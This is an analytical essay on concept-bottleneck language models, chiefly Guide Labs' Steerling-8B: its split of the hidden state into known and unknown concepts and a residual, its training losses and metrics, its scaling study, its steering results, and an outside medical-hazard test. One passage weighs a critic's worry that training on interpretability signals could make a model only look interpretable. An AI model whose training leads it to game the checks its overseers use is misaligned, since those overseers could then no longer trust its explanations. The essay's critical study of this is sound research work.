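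Ismail and colleagues penalise the cosine similarity between the two parts to separate them. This is a weaker safeguard than CB-LLM's adversary. For example, if c is a concept value, the named part could be (c, 0) and the unnamed part (0, c). Their cosine similarity is always 0, although the unnamed part contains a complete copy of the named part's information, which even a linear classifier would detect. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that their loss doesn't guarantee separation and that concept information can remain in the unnamed part.

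The bottleneck did not clearly make the models worse at predicting amino acids. On 10,000 antibodies, the 650-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 2.48, compared with 3.41 for ESM2, a standard protein model of the same size. At 150 million parameters, the bottleneck model did better than ESM2 but worse than three other models (3.20 against 2.62 to 2.97). Perplexity fell as model size increased up to 650 million parameters, but larger models were no easier to control.

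For the main control tests, Ismail and colleagues used only the 14 calculable concepts. For each concept, they tried to raise the value in the 10,000 proteins where it was lowest and lower it in the 10,000 where it was highest. They hid the 5% of letters that most hindered the desired change, set the concept to its maximum or minimum, and had the model fill the gaps. They then used the concept's formula to check whether the property had changed as intended.

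It did so almost every time, and the changes were about three times as large as in two comparison models that received the concepts as extra input. When the researchers tried to change electric charge and GRAVY, a measure of water repellence, at the same time, both moved in the intended direction in 94% of cases.

Ismail and colleagues put chance at around 50% for aromaticity, but it was probably higher. A protein with no F, W or Y can't become less aromatic, so almost any change to the proteins with the lowest values tends to raise those values. Choosing which letters to hide also helped, doubling the average effect compared with hiding letters at random. But one comparison model had both advantages, so they don't explain why the bottleneck model did better.

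In a more practical test, the researchers used their model to redesign siltuximab, an approved antibody drug, so that it would repel water less. Making at most five changes to the antibody, the model came second to LaMBO-2, a method they had trained specifically for that property. They assessed the designs by computer, so the test doesn't show whether the new antibodies would work as drugs.

The formulas also let researchers check what the output weights mean. As expected from chemistry, the concept for electric charge raised the logits of positively charged amino acids and lowered those of negatively charged ones. But the concept "molecular weight" had a negative weight for W, the heaviest amino acid, although a person who knew only the concept's name would have expected a positive one. Ismail and colleagues suggest that this reflects a bias in the data, such as W being rarer in some proteins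 than in others.

Most of the 718 concepts lack this advantage. To test the concepts "rice" and "human", the researchers set each to ten times its maximum value and used a classifier to identify which species the new proteins resembled. The classifier, which was 98% accurate on real proteins, assigned most of the new ones to the intended species. But this evidence relies on a classifier's predictions, as does RoBERTa's evaluation of CB-LLM's texts.

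Ordinary text also has properties that can be calculated, such as sentence length or the share of words in capitals, but they explain little of what people want to know about a model's writing. Concepts such as "overpriced" or "sarcastic" would explain more, but they have no formula, so people or other models have to decide where they apply, both when labelling the training texts and when judging whether steering has worked. They may disagree about a single review, and even when they agree on a label such as "sports", it is still unclear whether an article about a football club's share sale should count.

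## Steerling-8B: a language model trained with 33,000 named concepts

The CB-LLM experiments used at most 14 concepts to steer text, and the protein models had 718. Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026, is a language model with 8 billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts. The concepts range from subjects such as academic publishing to styles such as an analytical tone. Other language models, not people, labeled which texts contain each concept.

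Most of the evidence about the model comes from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report in which Guide Labs evaluated its own model. The company has a commercial interest in the results because it has built a platform on a later version of Steerling-8B (Plant and Guo, *Introducing Clarity*, 2026).

### What Guide Labs means by "inherently interpretable"

The technical report defines the term for a particular kind of explanation and a particular set of changes that someone might make to the model. For explanations by concepts, there are five conditions:

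- Nativeness: the concept values take part in computing the output.
- Agreement: the explanation predicts how far a logit moves when someone changes a concept value. If Δ is the actual movement and Δ̂ the predicted one, then |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for such changes.
- Interpretation: each concept's name and description match what its value encodes.
- Coverage: the concepts account for at least a share ζ of the prediction, and the explanation states how much is left over.

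Under the definition, a unit with leakage, such as one named "sports" that also encodes gender, can satisfy agreement but fails on interpretation. The definition doesn't fix ξ or ζ, so a developer who chose a low ζ could call a model inherently interpretable even if its concepts explained little. It also doesn't cover the rest of the network, so an explanation can show that "football" raised the logit for "goal" without showing how the layers below detected football.

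Steerling-8B offers two other kinds of explanation. One scores the words of the prompt using integrated gradients, the method that Schrouff and colleagues adapted for concepts. The baseline is a mask token, which the model has learned to treat as missing information. This makes it a more natural baseline than the black picture used for the image classifiers, but the method also averages gradients over points between the mask and the actual word, and the model was not trained on those points.

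The other kind retrieves similar passages from the training data. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes this as finding the data that "drove the output", but the technical report claims only that the passages are similar, not that they influenced the output.

### How the concepts got their names and labels

Guide Labs started with 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code. It cut them into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each, because a long document often covers several unrelated subjects. A language model, Mistral Small 3.1, then wrote 10 to 15 tags for each chunk. A passage about the Pokémon games, for example, got tags including "video-games", "shiny-mechanics" and "how-to".

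This produced about 14 million different tags. The researchers used a sentence-embedding model to group similar tags into 80,000 clusters. They discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had Mistral name and describe the rest, and merged near-duplicates, which left about 33,600 concepts. They also added roughly 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for topics related to AI alignment. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts and medicine for 8%.

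A smaller model then learned to assign these concepts and labelled all 11 billion chunks of the training data. Mistral rated how clearly the assigned concepts were present in new chunks, giving an average of 2.94 out of 5. Guide Labs counts a rating of 2 as a success, but the instructions to the judge define 2 as "minimal connection or only surface-level mention". A typical label therefore marks a concept that is moderately present, and many mark one that is barely present. People gave slightly higher ratings than Mistral, but they checked only 50 chunks at each of the earlier stages.

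Guide Labs also tested whether people could recognise the concepts. Nine people saw lists of words unusually common in a concept's chunks, without seeing its name. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their ratings, a borderline one in 28%, and none in 17%. In a second round, eight people rated how well several names fitted the words for 34 concepts. Mistral's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people 3.50, and names of related but wrong concepts 2.72 or less.

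So the names usually fit the texts they are based on. The study doesn't test whether Steerling-8B's units respond to what the names describe, because the researchers built the library before they trained the model.

### Splitting the hidden state

Steerling-8B writes in blocks of 64 tokens, while most language models write one token at a time. Each block begins as all mask tokens, which the model replaces in any order before it starts the next block. It learned to do this by restoring tokens that the researchers had hidden.

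For each position, the main part of the network computes a list of 4,096 activations, the hidden state h. An ordinary language model would multiply h by the output weights W_y of each token y to get that token's logit. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The known part k̂ is a sum over the named concepts. Each has a learned vector Kᵢ, which the model multiplies by a value kᵢ between 0 and 1 that it computes from h. The unknown part û is a similar sum over 101,196 concepts that the model learned without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains:

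k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ, û = Σ uⱼUⱼ, ε = h − k̂ − û

In the finished model, only the 32 strongest known and 128 strongest unknown concepts count at each position. The logit is then

logit(y) = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

Suppose h has only two numbers, (3, 2), and the output weights for the token "goal" are (1, 1). There are two known concepts and one unknown concept.

| Part | Value | Concept vector | Value × vector | Contribution to the logit |
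|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Football" | 0.8 | (2, 1) | (1.6, 0.8) | 2.4 |
| "Share sales" | 0.1 | (−1, 2) | (−0.1, 0.2) | 0.1 |
| Unknown concept | 0.4 | (3, 1) | (1.2, 0.4) | 1.6 |
| Residual | | | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.9 |
| **Total** | | | **(3, 2)** | **5.0** |

If someone sets "football" to 0 and keeps everything else fixed, including the residual, the logit falls by exactly 2.4. For changes of this kind, the explanation satisfies agreement with no error.

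### What the exact sum proves

The contributions would add up to the logit whatever the concept vectors were. If we replaced the vector for "football" with the arbitrary vector (0, −5), the concept would contribute −4 to the logit of "goal". The residual would become (1.9, 5.4) and contribute 7.3, so the total would still be −4 + 0.1 + 1.6 + 7.3 = 5.0.

This happens because the residual is h minus the other two parts, so adding all three gives back h. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) shows the same thing in a step-by-step diagram of the model's computation, where one step removes the concept information to get the residual and the next adds it back. As long as the model keeps the full residual and nobody edits a concept, every token gets the same logit as it would without the concept module.

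That makes it less certain that the concepts are native to the model. The values kᵢ resemble the output of a probe on h, and the exact sum alone doesn't show that the model needs them. The concepts have a role because the researchers randomly dropped part of the residual during training (10% at first and 30% later), so the output layer had to learn to work without some of it.

An earlier design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), avoided this problem by adding only the known and unknown parts, but it lost any information that neither part captured. Guide Labs later compared small models with and without the residual, and kept the residual because removing it reduced capability too much.

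The release announcement reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is better evidence than the exact sum, because it shows what the model can do with the concepts alone. The result can be consistent with the decision to keep the residual, because the earlier test left the residual out during training, while this one removed it afterwards. Many benchmarks also only require the model to choose among a few answers, which may require less information than writing text. The test kept the unknown concepts, so it doesn't show what the named concepts can do by themselves.

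### Four losses and the use of true labels

The main training minimised the sum of four losses:

- The language modelling loss falls as the model gets better at restoring hidden tokens from h̄.
- The concept loss falls as the known concept values get closer to the labels.
- The reconstruction loss falls as the unknown part gets closer to h minus the known part that the labels imply.
- The independence loss falls as the covariance between the known and unknown parts gets smaller.

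The labels apply to whole chunks, while the model computes concept values for single tokens. To compare them, the concept loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once among the hidden tokens of a chunk:

k_chunk = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₙ)

For three tokens with values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The model can therefore satisfy a label by detecting the concept at a single token. The formula also treats every unlabelled concept as absent, even though Guide Labs stresses that a missing label does not mean the concept is absent.

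Guide Labs argues that because the output layer is linear, covariance is the right measure of overlap between the known and unknown parts. The toy model in the previous section is a counterexample, because its unnamed units had no covariance with the topic and a linear output layer could still recover the topic from them. The loss also depends on scale, since halving every number in the unknown part cuts the loss to a quarter without making the two parts any less related.

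To limit leakage, the researchers borrowed from Koh and colleagues' independent training. At the start, the output layer always received the known part computed from the annotator's labels, which are guesses, rather than from the model's own concept values. The share of cases using labels fell to half during the main training and to zero in a later stage. The output layer therefore first learned what each concept contributes when its value is 0 or 1. In the later stage, it had to work with graded values, which can leak. None of the technical report's four interpretability metrics measures leakage.

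### How much goes through the named concepts?

Guide Labs measures the role of the concepts by their share of the logit, ignoring signs:

concept contribution = (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

In the example above, this is (2.5 + 1.6) / 5.0 = 0.82. For Steerling-8B, the average was 0.876.

That figure combines known and unknown concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the output comes from named concepts. In the example, the known share is 0.5. For Steerling-8B, it could in principle be anywhere between 0 and 0.876. Dividing |k̂ · W_y| alone by the same total would give the known share. The release announcement's figure of over 84% also combines the two kinds.

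I suspect the known share is much smaller than the total. Most named concepts describe what a chunk is about, and that subject rarely determines whether the next word is "the" or "a". The unknown part has four times as many concepts active at once, and its training target is everything the labels leave out. A high concept contribution may therefore mainly show that the unknown part reconstructs the hidden state well.

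The measure is also easy to inflate because it ignores signs. With the arbitrary vector for "football", the concept contribution is still (3.9 + 1.6) / 12.8 = 0.43. If the known part contributed 100 to a logit, the unknown part −96 and the residual 1, the measure would be 0.995, even though the known and unknown parts mostly cancel out.

To test the names, the researchers took the tokens that each concept's vector raises most and had Mistral rate how well those tokens fit the concept's name and description. For "academic publishers", fitting tokens would include "Wiley", "ISBN" and "paperback". The average score was 3.77, where 3 means the tokens "partially represent" the concept, with many unrelated ones, and 4 means they are mostly right with some noise. This is good evidence that the vectors usually raise suitable tokens, although Mistral also generated the original tags and names. The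 test doesn't show that a concept's value is high in the right texts.

The concept loss was meant to test that, but its final value of 0.002 is weak evidence. In one large sample, the annotator assigned about 8 of the 33,732 concepts to each chunk. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002. A more useful figure, from Guide Labs' announcement, is that a text with a known concept got a higher score than one without it 96.2% of the time. This measures agreement with the annotator, so any mistakes the model copied from the labels count as successes.

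### Capability and the scaling study

The table shows average benchmark scores for Steerling-8B and six open models of similar size, collected in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The first column averages seven benchmarks, and the second averages six benchmarks for versions of the models trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base model | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
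| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Guide Labs writes that the base model comes within about 10% of the other models' average, although those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It scores 6 points below that average and almost 16 below OLMo 2. The instruction-following version scores 12 points, or about a quarter, below the average of its peers. The comparison can't isolate the concept module's effect on these gaps, because the models also differ in training data, computing power and design.

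A fairer test compares models that differ only in whether they have a concept module. Guide Labs trained such pairs with main networks of up to 5 billion parameters, both in the usual left-to-right design and in Steerling-8B's design. It then fitted the formula

L = L∞ + A / P^α + B / D^β

where L is the loss on new text, P the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and L∞ the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. From the small models with a concept module, the formula predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual loss was 2.72, while a simpler extrapolation had predicted 2.25.

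The technical report concludes that the module causes a small, fixed shift rather than a penalty that grows with model size. Ismail and colleagues had earlier called this a "fixed tax". But the gap between the fitted curves changes with the amount of computation, C. For Steerling-8B's design, the best achievable loss fell in proportion to C^−0.053 without the module and C^−0.072 with it. If these trends continued, models with named concepts would eventually reach lower loss than those without them.

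Guide Labs doesn't claim this. It attributes the steeper curve to the smallest models, in which the concept module made up about 89% of the parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. That explanation is plausible, but it also means the study can't show precisely how much the module reduces a large model's performance. The study does provide evidence that the reduction doesn't grow over the range tested.

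The listed compute budgets for models with a concept module run from 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of 31, although the technical report describes the range as three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of these budgets.

The interpretability metrics also improved with computing power in the small models. Guide Labs extrapolated them to Steerling-8B in two ways, from computation alone and from parameters and tokens separately:

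| Metric | Forecast from computation | Forecast from parameters and tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match of names and tokens (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Across both designs, computation alone explained 49% to 75% of the variation among the small models, so much of it had other causes. The technical report highlights that the independence loss was lower, and so better, than the first forecast. But the loss was two and a half times as high as the second forecast, even though the formula behind that forecast explained 94% of the variation in this metric, compared with 75% for the first. The forecasts for the other metrics were close, though names and tokens matched less well than both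 forecasts had suggested, with an average rating of 3.77 instead of 3.97.

Larger models separated the known and unknown parts better, while more training data improved the match between names and tokens. A designer with a fixed budget therefore has to trade model size against training data.

### Entangled concepts and unreliable steering

The main training run used 1.2 trillion tokens. In its final third, the independence loss rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7, which meant the known and unknown parts were becoming entangled again. Guide Labs attributes the rise to two schedules that coincided. One had increased the share of hidden tokens until the model had little context left, and the other had made the output layer rely more on predicted concepts. The problem had not appeared in the small test runs, which is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating from them.

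The finished model also didn't respond reliably to steering. To steer it towards a concept, the researchers scaled the concept's vector to length 1, multiplied it by a strength γ and added it to the activations at every masked position, in every layer from a chosen one onwards. The values of about a third of the concepts, mostly less frequent ones, stayed near zero whatever the strength. Training had not included such changes to the activations, so steering did not meet Guide Labs' own condition of validity.

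The company therefore trained the model on another 150 billion tokens. It returned to a more even mix of masking levels and added a penalty for overlap between the known concepts and the residual. It also inserted four short phases of steering training, in which it added a concept's vector to the activations and trained the model to raise that concept's value and give more probability to words typical of it.

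As in AxBench, a language model gave each text for 72 random concepts two ratings from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for the quality of the writing. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two averages.

| | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Main training, prompting | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Main training, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
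| Further training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After the further training, steering scored higher, but it only matched the score that asking the model for the concept had reached before that training. In a shorter experiment, steering practice raised the combined score from 1.09 to 1.19 and barely changed the capability benchmark results, so the practice itself helped.

The independence loss fell from 1.91 at the end of the main training to 1.55. It then rose to 2.86 when Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions, which was higher than the late peak that the further training was meant to correct. The company suggests that questions and answers may involve more different concepts than neighbouring passages of ordinary text, but it hasn't established the cause. In this stage, the concept contribution improved slightly to 0.893, and the match between names and tokens improved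 slightly to 3.81.

The steering results are also weaker evidence about the explanations than they may seem. The exact sum describes what happens after the last layer, but the researchers add the steering vector earlier. The sum can't predict the vector's effect, which depends on how the remaining layers process it. Researchers also add post hoc concept vectors to earlier layers, but Steerling-8B learned its vectors, and how to respond to them, during training.

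To suppress a concept, the researchers push the activations the other way and also lower the logits of its typical words. Suppose the vector for academic publishing adds 3 to the logit of "publisher" and takes 2 away from "problem". Subtracting the vector would lower "publisher" by 3 but raise "problem" by 2, and a text about anything could fill up with problems. Guide Labs therefore changes only the logits that the concept raises:

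new logit = old logit − s × max(a, 0)

where a is the effect of the concept's vector on the token and s the strength of the suppression. This penalty is the same whether or not the concept is active in the text, so it works like a list of discouraged words. A successful suppression would not show that the concept had been responsible for those words.

### Do the explanations only look right?

Guide Labs argues that ordinary training gives a network no reason to organise its activations around ideas that people can name, so post hoc methods such as probes and sparse autoencoders may be looking for a structure that does not exist. Its *Steering Interpretable Language Models* calls the results "fragile artifacts". The technical report adds that two equally accurate models can work differently inside, so even a correct explanation of one may describe an accident of its training. Fixing the list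 of concepts before training is meant to avoid this. Two models trained with the same list would share concept names, but the units with those names might not behave alike. Training the model twice could test this.

In a LessWrong comment headed *Steerling-8B*, part of *simulus shortform*, simulus raised the opposite worry, that this kind of training could make the model look interpretable even if the named concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. simulus compares the concept module to a sparse autoencoder with an extra loss that matches its units to labels, and considers this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a name in AI safety for training a model on the signals people use to check it.

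The objection is strong when applied to the metrics. The concept loss and the independence loss are training losses, and the reconstruction loss pushes up the concept contribution. The match between names and tokens was an independent check at first, so the score of 3.73 after the main training is good evidence. But the steering practice then rewarded the model for linking concepts to their typical words, so later scores are no longer independent. The claim that the concepts might have no causal effect is harder to defend, since adding their vectors clearly changes the text. It remains uncertain whether the concepts shown for unsteered text are the ones that produced it.

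An outside test addressed that question more directly by changing the concept values. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Steerling-8B 400 short medical cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed action. A program searched the model's answers for certain words, such as those signalling an emergency. For each case, the researchers picked 20 concepts associated with that type of hazard and set their values by hand, then did the same with random concepts. The results cover the 132 hazards in cases written by a doctor.

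| Change | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Correct detections lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 | 25 |
| Hazard concepts set to high but realistic values | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 | 29 |

The hazard concepts did no better than random ones, and changing them did more harm than good. Setting them to 0 helped the model find more hazards, which should not have happened if their names described what it used to recognise a hazard.

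But the model may have been too weak for this test. Across all 400 cases, the unmodified model flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases, so it could hardly tell them apart and may have had little knowledge that changing the concepts could bring out. The version available at the time had not been trained to follow instructions. It also chose its words partly at random, so even a slight disturbance could change an answer. Basu and colleagues describe the 33,732 concepts as medical, although only 8% are. They steered the model by changing values in the concept module, whereas Guide Labs adds vectors in earlier layers.

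The same study tested post hoc methods on another model, Qwen 2.5 7B. A linear probe distinguished hazards from harmless cases almost perfectly, yet the model detected only 45% of the hazards. Steering with the mean difference between detected and missed hazards worked best, correcting 19 of 79 missed hazards and losing 4 of 65 correct detections. A vector found after training did better than concepts built in from the start, which fits poorly with Guide Labs' argument. However, Qwen had been trained to follow instructions and was better at the task to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show which approach would work better in the same model.
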